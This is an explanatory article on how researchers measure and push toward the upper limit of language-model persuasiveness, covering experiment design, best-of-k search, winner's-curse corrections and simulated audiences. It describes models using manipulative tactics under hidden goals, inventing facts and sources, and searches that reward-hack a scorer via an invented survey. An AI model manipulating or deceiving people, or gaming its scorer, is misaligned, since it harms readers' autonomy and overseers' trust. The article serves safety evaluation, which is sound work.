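# Measuring how persuasive language models can be by automatically generating and testing arguments

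## What is being measured, and how arguments are generated and tested

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text to write text of their own. Since the early 2020s, AI companies, universities and government bodies have run experiments to find out how well these models change people's minds. In some experiments, a model writes many arguments for the same claim, people or other programs score them, and researchers test the best ones on new readers. Researchers do this to estimate how far an AI system could move human opinion or behaviour if someone tried hard to make it persuasive.

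Regulators are interested in how persuasive language models can be. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

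### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish persuasion from other kinds of influence in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Coercion influences people through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

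Persuasion here includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. For example, a leaflet arguing that the town library should open on Sundays is rational persuasion if it shows how many residents work Monday to Saturday, but manipulation if it falsely claims that all the neighbours have already signed the petition.

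Other writers define persuasion more narrowly or more broadly. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon limits it to giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, capturing attention and even inventing new ideologies. El-Sayed and colleagues' middle position suits experiments best because, as they concede, the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

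Ratings usually measure how far someone's view moved but not what moved it, so they do not separate persuasion from manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and how often people changed their beliefs or actions. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a tactic when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. A large persuasive effect therefore does not prove manipulation, and a model may have considerable influence even if it rarely uses manipulative tactics.

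### From two ratings to a persuasive effect

Most human experiments follow a similar routine. The version that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used in their large conversational experiments runs as follows:

1. Participants consent, answer questions about themselves and receive one policy issue at random.
2. They rate their agreement with statements on that issue from 0 to 100 and explain their view in their own words.
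3. A computer assigns each person at random to a treatment group or a control group. People in the treatment group either talk with a model that argues for one side or read a static message, a single written text to which they cannot reply. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers debrief the participants and compare the groups.

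The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the treatment group and the control group after the treatment. Most studies report it in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 8 pp could come from everyone moving 8 points or from a tenth of the group moving 80, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

Suppose 400 people rate the claim about Sunday opening, and half of them then read an argument for it. These numbers are invented:

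| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 52 | 63 | +11 |
| Control | 52 | 55 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the final difference between the two groups, 63 − 55 = 8 percentage points. Without a control group, the estimate would be 11 points, because it would include the 3-point rise that occurred even among people who read no argument. That rise may have occurred because the first question made people think about the library, or because some answered carelessly the first time.

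The mistake grows when a study includes only opponents of the claim. Some people who rate the claim at 20 are usually closer to 35 and happened to answer low that day. Their second rating will tend to be higher, whatever they have read. Ratings in a control group of opponents rise in the same way, so comparing the two groups cancels out this rise.

The first rating drops out of the subtraction, but adjusting for it makes the estimate much more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 200 people, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval around the 8 pp effect runs from about 3 to 13. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, a regression that adjusts for the first rating cuts the unexplained standard deviation from 25 to 15. This narrows the interval to about 5 to 11 with no extra participants.

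*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found that asking the same question twice made results much more precise without biasing them. Survey researchers used to worry that it would distort the answers, for instance because people want to look consistent. The paper drew on only six experiments, but a later replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, varied the design of six classic experiments across three samples totaling 13,163 American adults. It concluded that repeated measures are better for most survey experiments.

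Even with random assignment, people who have just read a one-sided argument can guess what the researcher hopes to see, while people in the control group often cannot. Anthropic raised this concern in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), noting that some participants may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable. It also noted that people may stay close to their first answer simply because they have already given it, which would understate the shift.

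The choice of control group also changes what the result means. Anthropic measured opinion on a scale from 1 to 7 and reported the change from before to after. As a check, it showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. This check is weak because people's answers may drift on an open policy question even if they don't on a settled fact. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that both groups had the experience of talking to a machine. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read cards that already favoured one side. Their results therefore show how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and aren't comparable with effects measured against a neutral chat.

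### The generate-and-test loop

The routine above measures how persuasive a single argument or way of arguing is. The generate-and-test loop uses that routine to search for a more persuasive one. For example, a team might want to know how strong a case a model can make for opening the library on Sundays.

The team first asks the model for 40 candidate arguments of about 200 words each. It varies the instructions so that the candidates aren't nearly identical. Some rely on visitor statistics, some tell the story of a nurse who works six days a week, and some appeal to fairness. Anthropic used four different instructions, one of which allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Hackenburg and colleagues used eight in 2025, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a plain request to be as persuasive as possible.

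A scorer then ranks the candidates. In the simplest version, called best-of-k, the team generates k candidates and uses the one with the highest score. In a longer version, the team shows the model its five best arguments with their scores, asks for 40 new ones that build on them, and repeats this until the scores stop rising.

The last step is a held-out test, in which the team recruits people who had no part in the scoring and randomly assigns them to read the winning argument, an ordinary candidate that wasn't selected, or nothing persuasive. For example, a winning argument that scored 14 percentage points during the search might move the new readers by only 9. Such a drop is normal because the highest of 40 noisy scores is usually partly luck. If the ordinary candidate moves readers by 6 points, the search added 3 points of persuasive effect.

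In a conversation, the candidates are replies, and the loop can run at every turn. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. In later experiments, each time the AI replied, the reward model chose from 12 or 20 candidates the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers then used participants' opinions to measure how persuasive the resulting conversations were.

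### Who does the scoring, and what it costs

Human participants are the most direct scorers, but they are expensive. To compare any two of the 40 library arguments with a standard error of 1 point, the team needs about 450 readers per argument, even after adjusting for first ratings, or 18,000 readings in total. At £12 an hour, the basic rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary crowd workers in 2026, a five-minute reading costs £1, so one round of scoring costs £18,000 before platform fees. Using conversations instead of readings would nearly triple the cost if they lasted 14 minutes, the median in that study.

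Testing arguments on language models instead of people costs much less. A model acting as judge can rank all 40 arguments in minutes. A program can also simulate an audience by playing a resident with a given opinion, reading the argument or replying to it, and reporting a new rating. With either method, the machine may not respond as people do. In 2024 Anthropic found that its models' scores did not track human ratings well, and suspected that the models favoured their own writing or agreed too readily with whatever they read.

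A reward model falls in between. It needs many human results before it can score anything, but after that each score takes little compute. Its predictions are most reliable for arguments and people similar to those in its training data, and a search for unusually strong arguments tends to produce ones unlike that data.

### Why look for an upper limit

An average over ordinary requests is the right measure of what happens when ordinary users ask a chatbot for a persuasive paragraph. But a political campaign, a fraudster or a hostile government will not stop at the first draft. They can try many instructions, train the model further and keep what works. A safety test that skips those steps only measures how persuasive the model is when its user makes little effort.

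Averaging over instructions can hide how persuasive a model is at its most persuasive, which a safety test should find. Anthropic averaged each model's score over four instructions, although the one that permitted invented facts was the most persuasive overall. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a plain instruction to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.34 percentage points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.60 percentage points. A team that had tried only the plain instruction would have underestimated its models and had no sign of the error in its results.

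Elicitation is specialists' term for the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main methods, which include better prompts, access to outside tools, and generating several candidates and choosing the best. The generate-and-test loop is therefore a form of elicitation. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold would. Developers who sign the European Commission's code promise to elicit as much from a model as people likely to misuse it could.

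How much effort is enough remains unsettled. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also takes the motivated bad actor as its benchmark, but concedes that some further improvement will always be possible, so there is no clear stopping point. Persuasion experiments also face an ethical limit, because researchers cannot freely let a model lie to strangers or frighten them to see how well these tactics work. Linch argues that, for this reason among others, experiments probably understate what current models could do.

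### Three kinds of limit

An upper limit is the largest persuasive effect attainable under stated conditions of model, format, audience and time. A search that finds an effect of 9 percentage points shows that the limit is at least that high, but it cannot rule out a larger effect. Which larger effects would count depends on which conditions are allowed to change.

The narrowest limit is the most that one model can achieve with a fixed number of candidates (say, 40), a given scorer and no further training. More candidates or a better scorer may raise it. Hackenburg and colleagues described the gain from their reward model as probably a lower bound, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction.

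The format of a message limits how persuasive it can be, whichever model writes it. A 200-word message has no room to answer a reader's objection, and conversations in the 2025 experiments moved people 41% to 52% more than static messages from the same models. Speed and length also matter within conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the pace and message length of human debaters in 2026, it lost its advantage over them. An upper limit measured for static messages therefore doesn't apply to chatbots.

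The broadest limit is human persuadability, the most that any persuader could move a given group of people in a given time. Some theories of communication hold that hard psychological limits exist, but no experiment has located one. The scale sets only a trivial limit, since no argument can produce an effect above 45 pp if the control group in the library example ends at 55. If a search stops improving below that, the readers may have reached their limit, or the model may be unable to find better arguments. Evidence for a human limit would be stronger if very different models and search methods stopped improving at the same effect size with the same kind of audience. Even then, they might all miss the same arguments, since most language models learn from much the same text.

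## What theory says about finding a limit by search

The library team's search gives only a lower bound on how persuasive an argument can be, since the best possible argument must do at least as well as the best one tested. To estimate the maximum, researchers must also assume something about the arguments nobody has written yet or about the readers. They might assume that the effects of arguments follow a bell curve, and use the spread among the tested ones to estimate how rare a much better one would be. Or they might assume that readers reason in a specified way, and calculate the largest effect any message could have on them.

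### The gain from choosing the best of k

Suppose that the true effects of a model's candidates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that the scores are also normally distributed, and that ρ is the correlation between scores and true effects. The average gain from best-of-k then follows in three steps.

1. Express each score as z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average score.
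2. If scores and effects are jointly normal, a candidate with score z has a true effect that is, on average, ρσz above that of a typical candidate. With a perfect scorer (ρ = 1) the whole lead is real, and with a useless one (ρ = 0) none of it is.
3. Best-of-k picks the highest z. The highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages a known number, m(k), which is about 1.63 for 12 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

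The expected gain over a randomly chosen candidate is therefore ρσm(k). If true effects have a spread of 2 pp, the gains in percentage points are:

| Candidates | m(k) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 |

With the weak scorer, going from 12 candidates to 100 adds half a point but takes eight times the work. Doubling the scorer's correlation to 0.6 adds a full point with the same 12 candidates. The team would need more than 1,000 candidates to get the same gain with the weak scorer.

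The spread σ matters as much as the correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 reward model, which chose among 12 or 20 replies, helped less with the most advanced commercial models than with open-source ones. They suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. Varied instructions help by increasing the spread, as long as they don't lower the average too much.

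Personnel psychologists have long used nearly the same formula to decide whether a hiring test is worth its price. *Utility analysis* (Cabrera and Raju, 2001) describes a version that calculates an employer's gain. It multiplies the number of people hired, the spread of job performance in money, the correlation between test and performance, and the average standardised test score of those hired, then subtracts the cost of testing all applicants. The cost of testing matters for persuasion too, since each extra candidate argument costs the same to score but adds less than the one before.

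The correlation must be measured among candidate arguments for the same claim, because a scorer may correctly predict that arguments for longer library hours move people more than arguments for higher taxes and still be unable to tell a good library argument from a poor one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this problem in ordinary chatbot answers to 5,000 user requests, with four answers per request. Across all the answers, the judging model's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing by the judge's scores captured 21% of what perfect selection would have gained over a random choice. The formula predicts a share equal to ρ, or 27%. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers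 the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. When the judge compared two answers directly, the captured share rose from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Now suppose human readers score 100 arguments whose true effects have a spread of 1 pp, and each measured effect has a random error of 2 pp. The measured effects then have a spread of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 pp, and the best of the 100 will appear to be about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 pp above average. A fifth of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences, so on average only a fifth of that lead, about 1.1 pp, is real.

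Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it also invalidates the usual confidence interval, which assumes that nobody chose the argument for its high score. They offer a corrected interval that adjusts to how strong the selection was.

For the study of upper limits, it matters what the winner's score is compared with. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities, which take these values in the example:

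- The selective winner's curse is the gap between the winner's measured effect and its own true effect, here 5.6 − 1.1 = 4.5 pp.
- The global winner's curse is the gap between the winner's measured effect and the true effect of the best argument in the pool. The best of 100 arguments with a spread of 1 pp is on average 2.5 pp above the mean, so this gap is 3.1 pp.
- Regret is what the team loses by picking the wrong argument, here 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4 pp.

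Without a correction, the team would overestimate the effect of the best argument in its pool by 3.1 percentage points. Even a perfect measurement of the winner's true effect would underestimate the best argument's effect by 1.4 points, because the winner is usually not the best argument. An unbiased test of the winner therefore gives a cautious lower bound, even for the best of the arguments already written.

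These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) restates a 1954 formula for the worst case when the errors are independent and share one distribution of any shape. For 100 equally persuasive arguments with an error of 2 pp, the top score is too high by an average of 5 pp if the errors follow a bell curve and 14 pp if they follow the worst possible distribution. Errors in averages over dozens of readers come close to a bell curve. A machine judge's errors do not if it is usually accurate but occasionally scores an argument far too high, so its top scores are less trustworthy.

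### Fresh readers, rotation and shrinkage

A held-out test removes the selective winner's curse because the new readers' random errors are unrelated to why the argument won. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove that one fresh score of the winner is enough to remove this bias. A single score is still very noisy, so in practice the team needs hundreds of new readers.

Cross-fitting makes fuller use of a fixed group of readers. The team divides them at random into three groups, A, B and C. It picks the best argument using the ratings from A and B and measures that argument in C. Then it picks with B and C and measures in A, picks with C and A and measures in B, and averages the three results. In each round, the ratings used to measure the argument are separate from those used to pick it. The rounds may pick different arguments, so the average shows how well the selection procedure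 works, not how persuasive any single argument is. It also applies to selection with only two-thirds of the readers. Shah and Li prove that, in general, no calculation on the same scores can give an unbiased estimate for selection with all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used cross-fitting in 2025 to estimate how persuasive their strongest combinations of model, instruction and training were.

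Shrinkage needs no extra readers. It pulls each measured effect towards the average of all the arguments, keeping only the share

α = (true variance) ÷ (true variance + error variance).

In the example, α = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, which reduces the apparent lead of 5.6 pp to 1.1 pp. The team has to estimate the true variance from its own data, so the method works best with many arguments. If one argument is far better than the rest, shrinkage will understate its effect, which is a problem when the aim is to find an upper limit.

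In simulations with two options, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's true effect when the options were equal or differed by up to half a standard deviation of individual outcomes. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected score did best, because chance rarely decided the winner. Persuasive arguments for the same claim usually differ by a few points, while individual ratings vary by 15 or more, so a persuasion study needs to correct the winner's score.

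Arguments must be chosen and measured on completely separate data. A team might choose arguments by readers' answers to one question and report the same readers' answers to a similar one. If the scores used for choosing correlate at only 0.2 with the errors in the reported effects, and those effects have a standard error of 2 pp, choosing the best of 100 arguments still adds about 0.2 × 2 × 2.51 = 1 pp of false effect. *The random analyst* (2026) proves that a large enough search can amplify even a vanishing dependence into a substantial bias. The standard error stays about the same as for an argument chosen in advance, so the published confidence interval would have the usual width but be centered on the wrong value.

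### How many readers a test needs

The number of readers needed in each group to detect a true difference d is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the spread of final ratings left after adjusting for first ratings. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With s = 15 points and d = 2 pp, n is about 880. A held-out test that compares the winner, an ordinary candidate and a control group therefore needs about 2,640 people. At £1 a reading, that costs £2,640 before platform fees.

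Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many readers. To confirm the winner's 1.1 pp advantage in the earlier example, the team would need nearly 3,000 readers per group.

There is also a choice between many arguments with few readers each and few arguments with many. Suppose the team can pay for 10,000 readings, true effects have a spread of 2 pp, and s is again 15. The formula ρσm(k) then gives these true gains:

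| Arguments | Readers per argument | Correlation of score with true effect | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 3.0 pp |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 4.0 pp |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.39 | 2.5 pp |

Testing only ten arguments gives the team precise scores but too few arguments to choose from. With 1,000 arguments, mostly luck decides the winner.

Predictions from a language model can reduce the number of readers needed even if the model is a poor judge of arguments. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) tests this in simulations with eight options, pairing each real observation with a simulated prediction of it. The predictions ranked the options in the opposite order from the truth, so anyone relying on them alone would have picked the worst one. They still cut the number of real observations needed, because within each option they tracked which individual results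 would be high or low. The library team could similarly have a model predict each reader's final rating, then subtract the predictable part. If predictions and ratings correlate at 0.6 after the other adjustments, the unexplained variance and the number of readers needed both fall by 36%.

If persuasion stops rising as a search tests more candidates, that is weak evidence that readers have reached their limit, because slow growth looks the same as no growth in a study of ordinary size. With ρ = 0.3 and σ = 2 pp, going from 20 candidates to 100 should add about 0.4 pp, and a team would need about 24,000 readers per group to detect this reliably.

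### When a search exploits the scorer's errors

A larger search never does harm in the bell-curve model, but it can if the scorer makes a particular kind of mistake that the search can find. Suppose one candidate in 100 cites an invented survey of the town's residents, and a machine judge always ranks such a candidate first. Local readers find the survey implausible, so the argument is 4 pp less persuasive than an ordinary one. For the other candidates, ρ = 0.3 and σ = 2 pp, as before.

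| Candidates | Chance that at least one cites the survey | Expected true gain over an ordinary candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | +0.5 pp |
| 12 | 11% | +0.4 pp |
| 20 | 18% | +0.2 pp |
| 100 | 63% | −2.0 pp |

As the number of candidates increases down the table, the judge's top score keeps rising, but the true effect peaks at about seven candidates and then falls below that of a random pick. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

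*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) contains a general proof for tasks with right and wrong answers. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top-scored one is right approaches the scorer's accuracy at the top of its scoring range. An unlimited search gains nothing from finding an excellent candidate if the scorer gives its highest scores to others. A scorer's average accuracy is thus a poor guide to how it will perform in a long search.

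A scorer's training data also limits how much searching is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under bell-curve assumptions the true gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K measures how far selection moves the model's output from what it would ordinarily write. For best-of-k, K is log k − (k − 1)/k. M is the number of pairwise comparisons of responses used to train the scorer, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. For 12 candidates, K is 1.57 and the bound is 1.77σ, close to the 1.63σ that a perfect scorer achieves. Once K exceeds the data-dependent term, further searching cannot raise the bound and may lead to over-optimisation.

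To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained smaller scorers on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the scorers to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each request. The largest true gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The result supports the shape of the curve, but it gives no figure for persuasion because no people took part and the scorers judged general chatbot answers.

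A team can check for over-optimisation by running searches of several sizes, say 5, 20 and 100 candidates, and testing the winners on new readers. If the scorer's marks rise with search size while the effect on new readers falls, the search is exploiting the scorer's errors. The check fails when the new readers share those errors. For example, if the people scoring a search tend to give the answer that the researcher hopes for, the search may select arguments that make that answer obvious, and new readers who answer the same question will make the same mistake. To catch this, researchers need a different kind of outcome, such as a donation, a signature or an answer given weeks later.

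### A setting with an exact ceiling

One economic model lets researchers calculate the upper limit of persuasion without testing any messages. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if she believes, after hearing the evidence, that the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out but must by law report its full result honestly.

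Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfectly revealing one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is then guilty with probability exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor obtains 60 convictions, half of them wrongful, even though the judge is fully rational and knows that the investigation was designed to produce them.

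No other investigation can produce more convictions. Honest evidence doesn't change how many defendants are guilty, so the judge's beliefs across the 100 cases must still average 0.3. The judge convicts only when their belief in guilt is at least 0.5. If they convict a share c of the defendants, the average belief is at least 0.5c, so c cannot exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor could gain no more from this judge under other rules of communication, including ones that allow lies or concealment. Being allowed to lie doesn't raise the maximum, because a rational listener discounts what a liar says.

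The model also predicts that even the best investigation leaves the judge's average belief at 0.3, although it changes the judge's decisions. If people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 over many such cases, an experimenter would measure a persuasive effect of zero. Experiments with language models find average shifts of 8 percentage points and more, so their participants must differ from this judge, or their ratings must express something other than probabilities. Both are likely, because real readers depart from the model's assumptions in several ways and agreement with a policy depends partly on values.

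The assumption of a shared starting belief often fails. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two rational people start from different beliefs, each expects better information to move the other, on average, towards their own view. A persuader who has the facts right can then shift the average belief of readers who started out wrong. Persuaders may also not know what their audience believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants and must choose an investigation that works for any starting belief consistent with that figure.

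The theory also assumes that listeners "understand how information is generated" (Kamenica, 2019). But someone who reads a one-sided argument about the library may not account for the evidence it leaves out. If the judge took every report of guilt at face value, a prosecutor free to lie could win convictions in all 100 cases, so the 60% limit does not apply to credulous people.

The maximum may be lower for cautious people. If the judge regards a wrongful conviction as twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the belief in guilt required to convict rises to two-thirds and the maximum conviction rate falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.67 = 45%. A prosecutor who still designed the investigation to bring the belief only to 0.5 would win no convictions. Robertson studies such a judge, for whom the harm of a wrongful conviction weighs more than the benefit of a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain even if this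 aversion is extreme, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate it.

Applying the calculation to a real debate would also require a list of everything that might be true and relevant. The economist Tadepalli, in a post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, expects this to be impossible in practice in most cases. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use the theory to design games in which language models persuade one another, but acknowledge that realistic persuasion may depart from its assumptions. According to the theory, the limit for human readers depends on their starting beliefs, how much it takes to change their decision and how well they allow for the persuader's motives, but the theory cannot provide a figure for that limit.

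### The rating scale and human vigilance

The top of the 0–100 scale is usually far away, but it matters when researchers compare audiences. If the control group ends at 55, an effect of 8 pp covers 18% of the remaining distance to 100. If it ends at 90, the same effect covers 80%. A search on a popular claim may therefore stop improving because participants are already near the top of the scale. To avoid this, Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for their first experiment in 2025 partly for their moderate initial support. People who start out opposed to a claim also have more room to move, which is one reason effects among them often look larger than effects among everyone.

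Human psychology might limit persuasion at a point well inside the scale. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people have evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them. Speakers often gain by misleading listeners, so listeners who believed everything would regularly lose out and eventually stop listening. Communication could therefore last only among people who filter what they hear. In this account, people compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and examine the reasons given. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as a reason why gains in AI persuasion may hit hard limits.

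The theory predicts that people will resist weak arguments and untrustworthy speakers, but will resist good arguments much less, since vigilant people should accept them. A model that can produce relevant facts on any subject may therefore persuade vigilant people honestly, and the 2025 experiments fit this reading. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared their eight instructions, they found that each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in persuasive effect. This relationship has to level off, since 200 extra claims would otherwise move people by 60 points, but the experiments did not show where.

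Vigilance also depends on being able to check claims. People judge a speaker partly by signs of competence, such as detailed knowledge and quick answers to objections. These signs are hard for a human to fake, but a language model produces them whether or not its claims are true. Few people can verify 25 claims during a ten-minute conversation. In the same experiments, the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, so participants evidently did not reject enough of the false claims to cancel the gain. However, explicitly telling one model to use made-up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, which gives some support to Mercier and Sperber. Their theory gives reasons to expect a limit but doesn't predict how many points that limit would allow, so a large effect in an experiment cannot refute the theory, nor can a small one show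 that the limit is near.

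## Can machine judges and simulated audiences stand in for people?

If the library team lets a language model rank its 40 arguments, it saves the £18,000 that a round of human scoring would cost. The saving is only worthwhile if the model's scores follow what the arguments do to readers. Suppose the team already knows the true effects of three arguments, in percentage points, and asks two machine judges to predict them. The numbers are invented:

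| Argument | True effect | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor statistics | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| Appeal to fairness | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The nurse's story | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Judge B gets the average effect exactly right, at 6.3 pp, but ranks the weakest argument first. Judge A doubles every effect but still ranks the strongest first. A team that wants to measure a model's persuasiveness without recruiting anyone needs a scorer with the right average. A team running a generate-and-test loop can tolerate a wrong average, but it needs a scorer that correctly ranks arguments for the same claim. The ranking must also hold among arguments optimised against the scorer, meaning those a search kept because the scorer rated them highly. This is harder, because a search tends to keep arguments that the scorer overrates, such as one that cites an invented survey.

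### Predicting how far people will move

Some of the best evidence on averages comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions of hypothetical Americans and the material from each experiment, and asked how those people would answer. They then compared the simulated answers between treatment and control groups to predict each effect.

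The 2024 version of *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

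However, the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley's commentary on the study. Halving every prediction would fix this only if the error were constant, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it is. Li and Ji used three small commercial models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a test of 11 ways to change views and behaviour on climate change. The simulated effects missed the real ones by about 9 percentage points on average, while ordinary regressions missed by about 4. The size of the simulation error depended on the country, the outcome and the prompt.

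A simulated audience can give realistic answers and still get a persuasive effect wrong. The effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups' average answers, so errors shared by both groups cancel. If simulated answers are 20 points too high in both groups, the effect is exactly right. Answers that are 2 points too high in the treatment group and 2 too low in the control group are much closer to real people's, but they put the effect off by 4 points. Researchers often validate a simulated audience by checking whether its answers look like real people's. Li and Ji's models did well on that check, missing individual answers by 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions, but it doesn't show whether the errors cancel.

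Choosing a prompt for realism can therefore make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models sample answers from similar respondents, individual predictions were more accurate than under any other prompt tested, but the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For climate action, one model's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the models reason from a psychological theory of values and norms reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing prompts for realism would not reliably have led to this one.

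In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. These errors concern what people think now, so they don't prove that simulated persuasive effects are wrong, but they could still spoil a test. If 95% of a simulated audience already agrees that the library should open on Sundays, hardly anyone is left to persuade. Using simulated audiences to tailor arguments to particular groups would also be risky. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions in the 2024 study correlated poorly with differences in effect between demographic groups and with the results of field experiments.

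Predicting behaviour is harder than predicting opinion. Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages, sometimes removing their persuasive force and sometimes reversing it. Reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered the simulated effect on belief by 4.5 points, as it should. The simulated effect on action fell by only 1.3 points, and it rose by 3.5 points when Li and Ji removed the message's persuasive force instead. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among real participants but at 0.39 or more in the simulations, which suggests that the models predicted people's actions largely from their beliefs.

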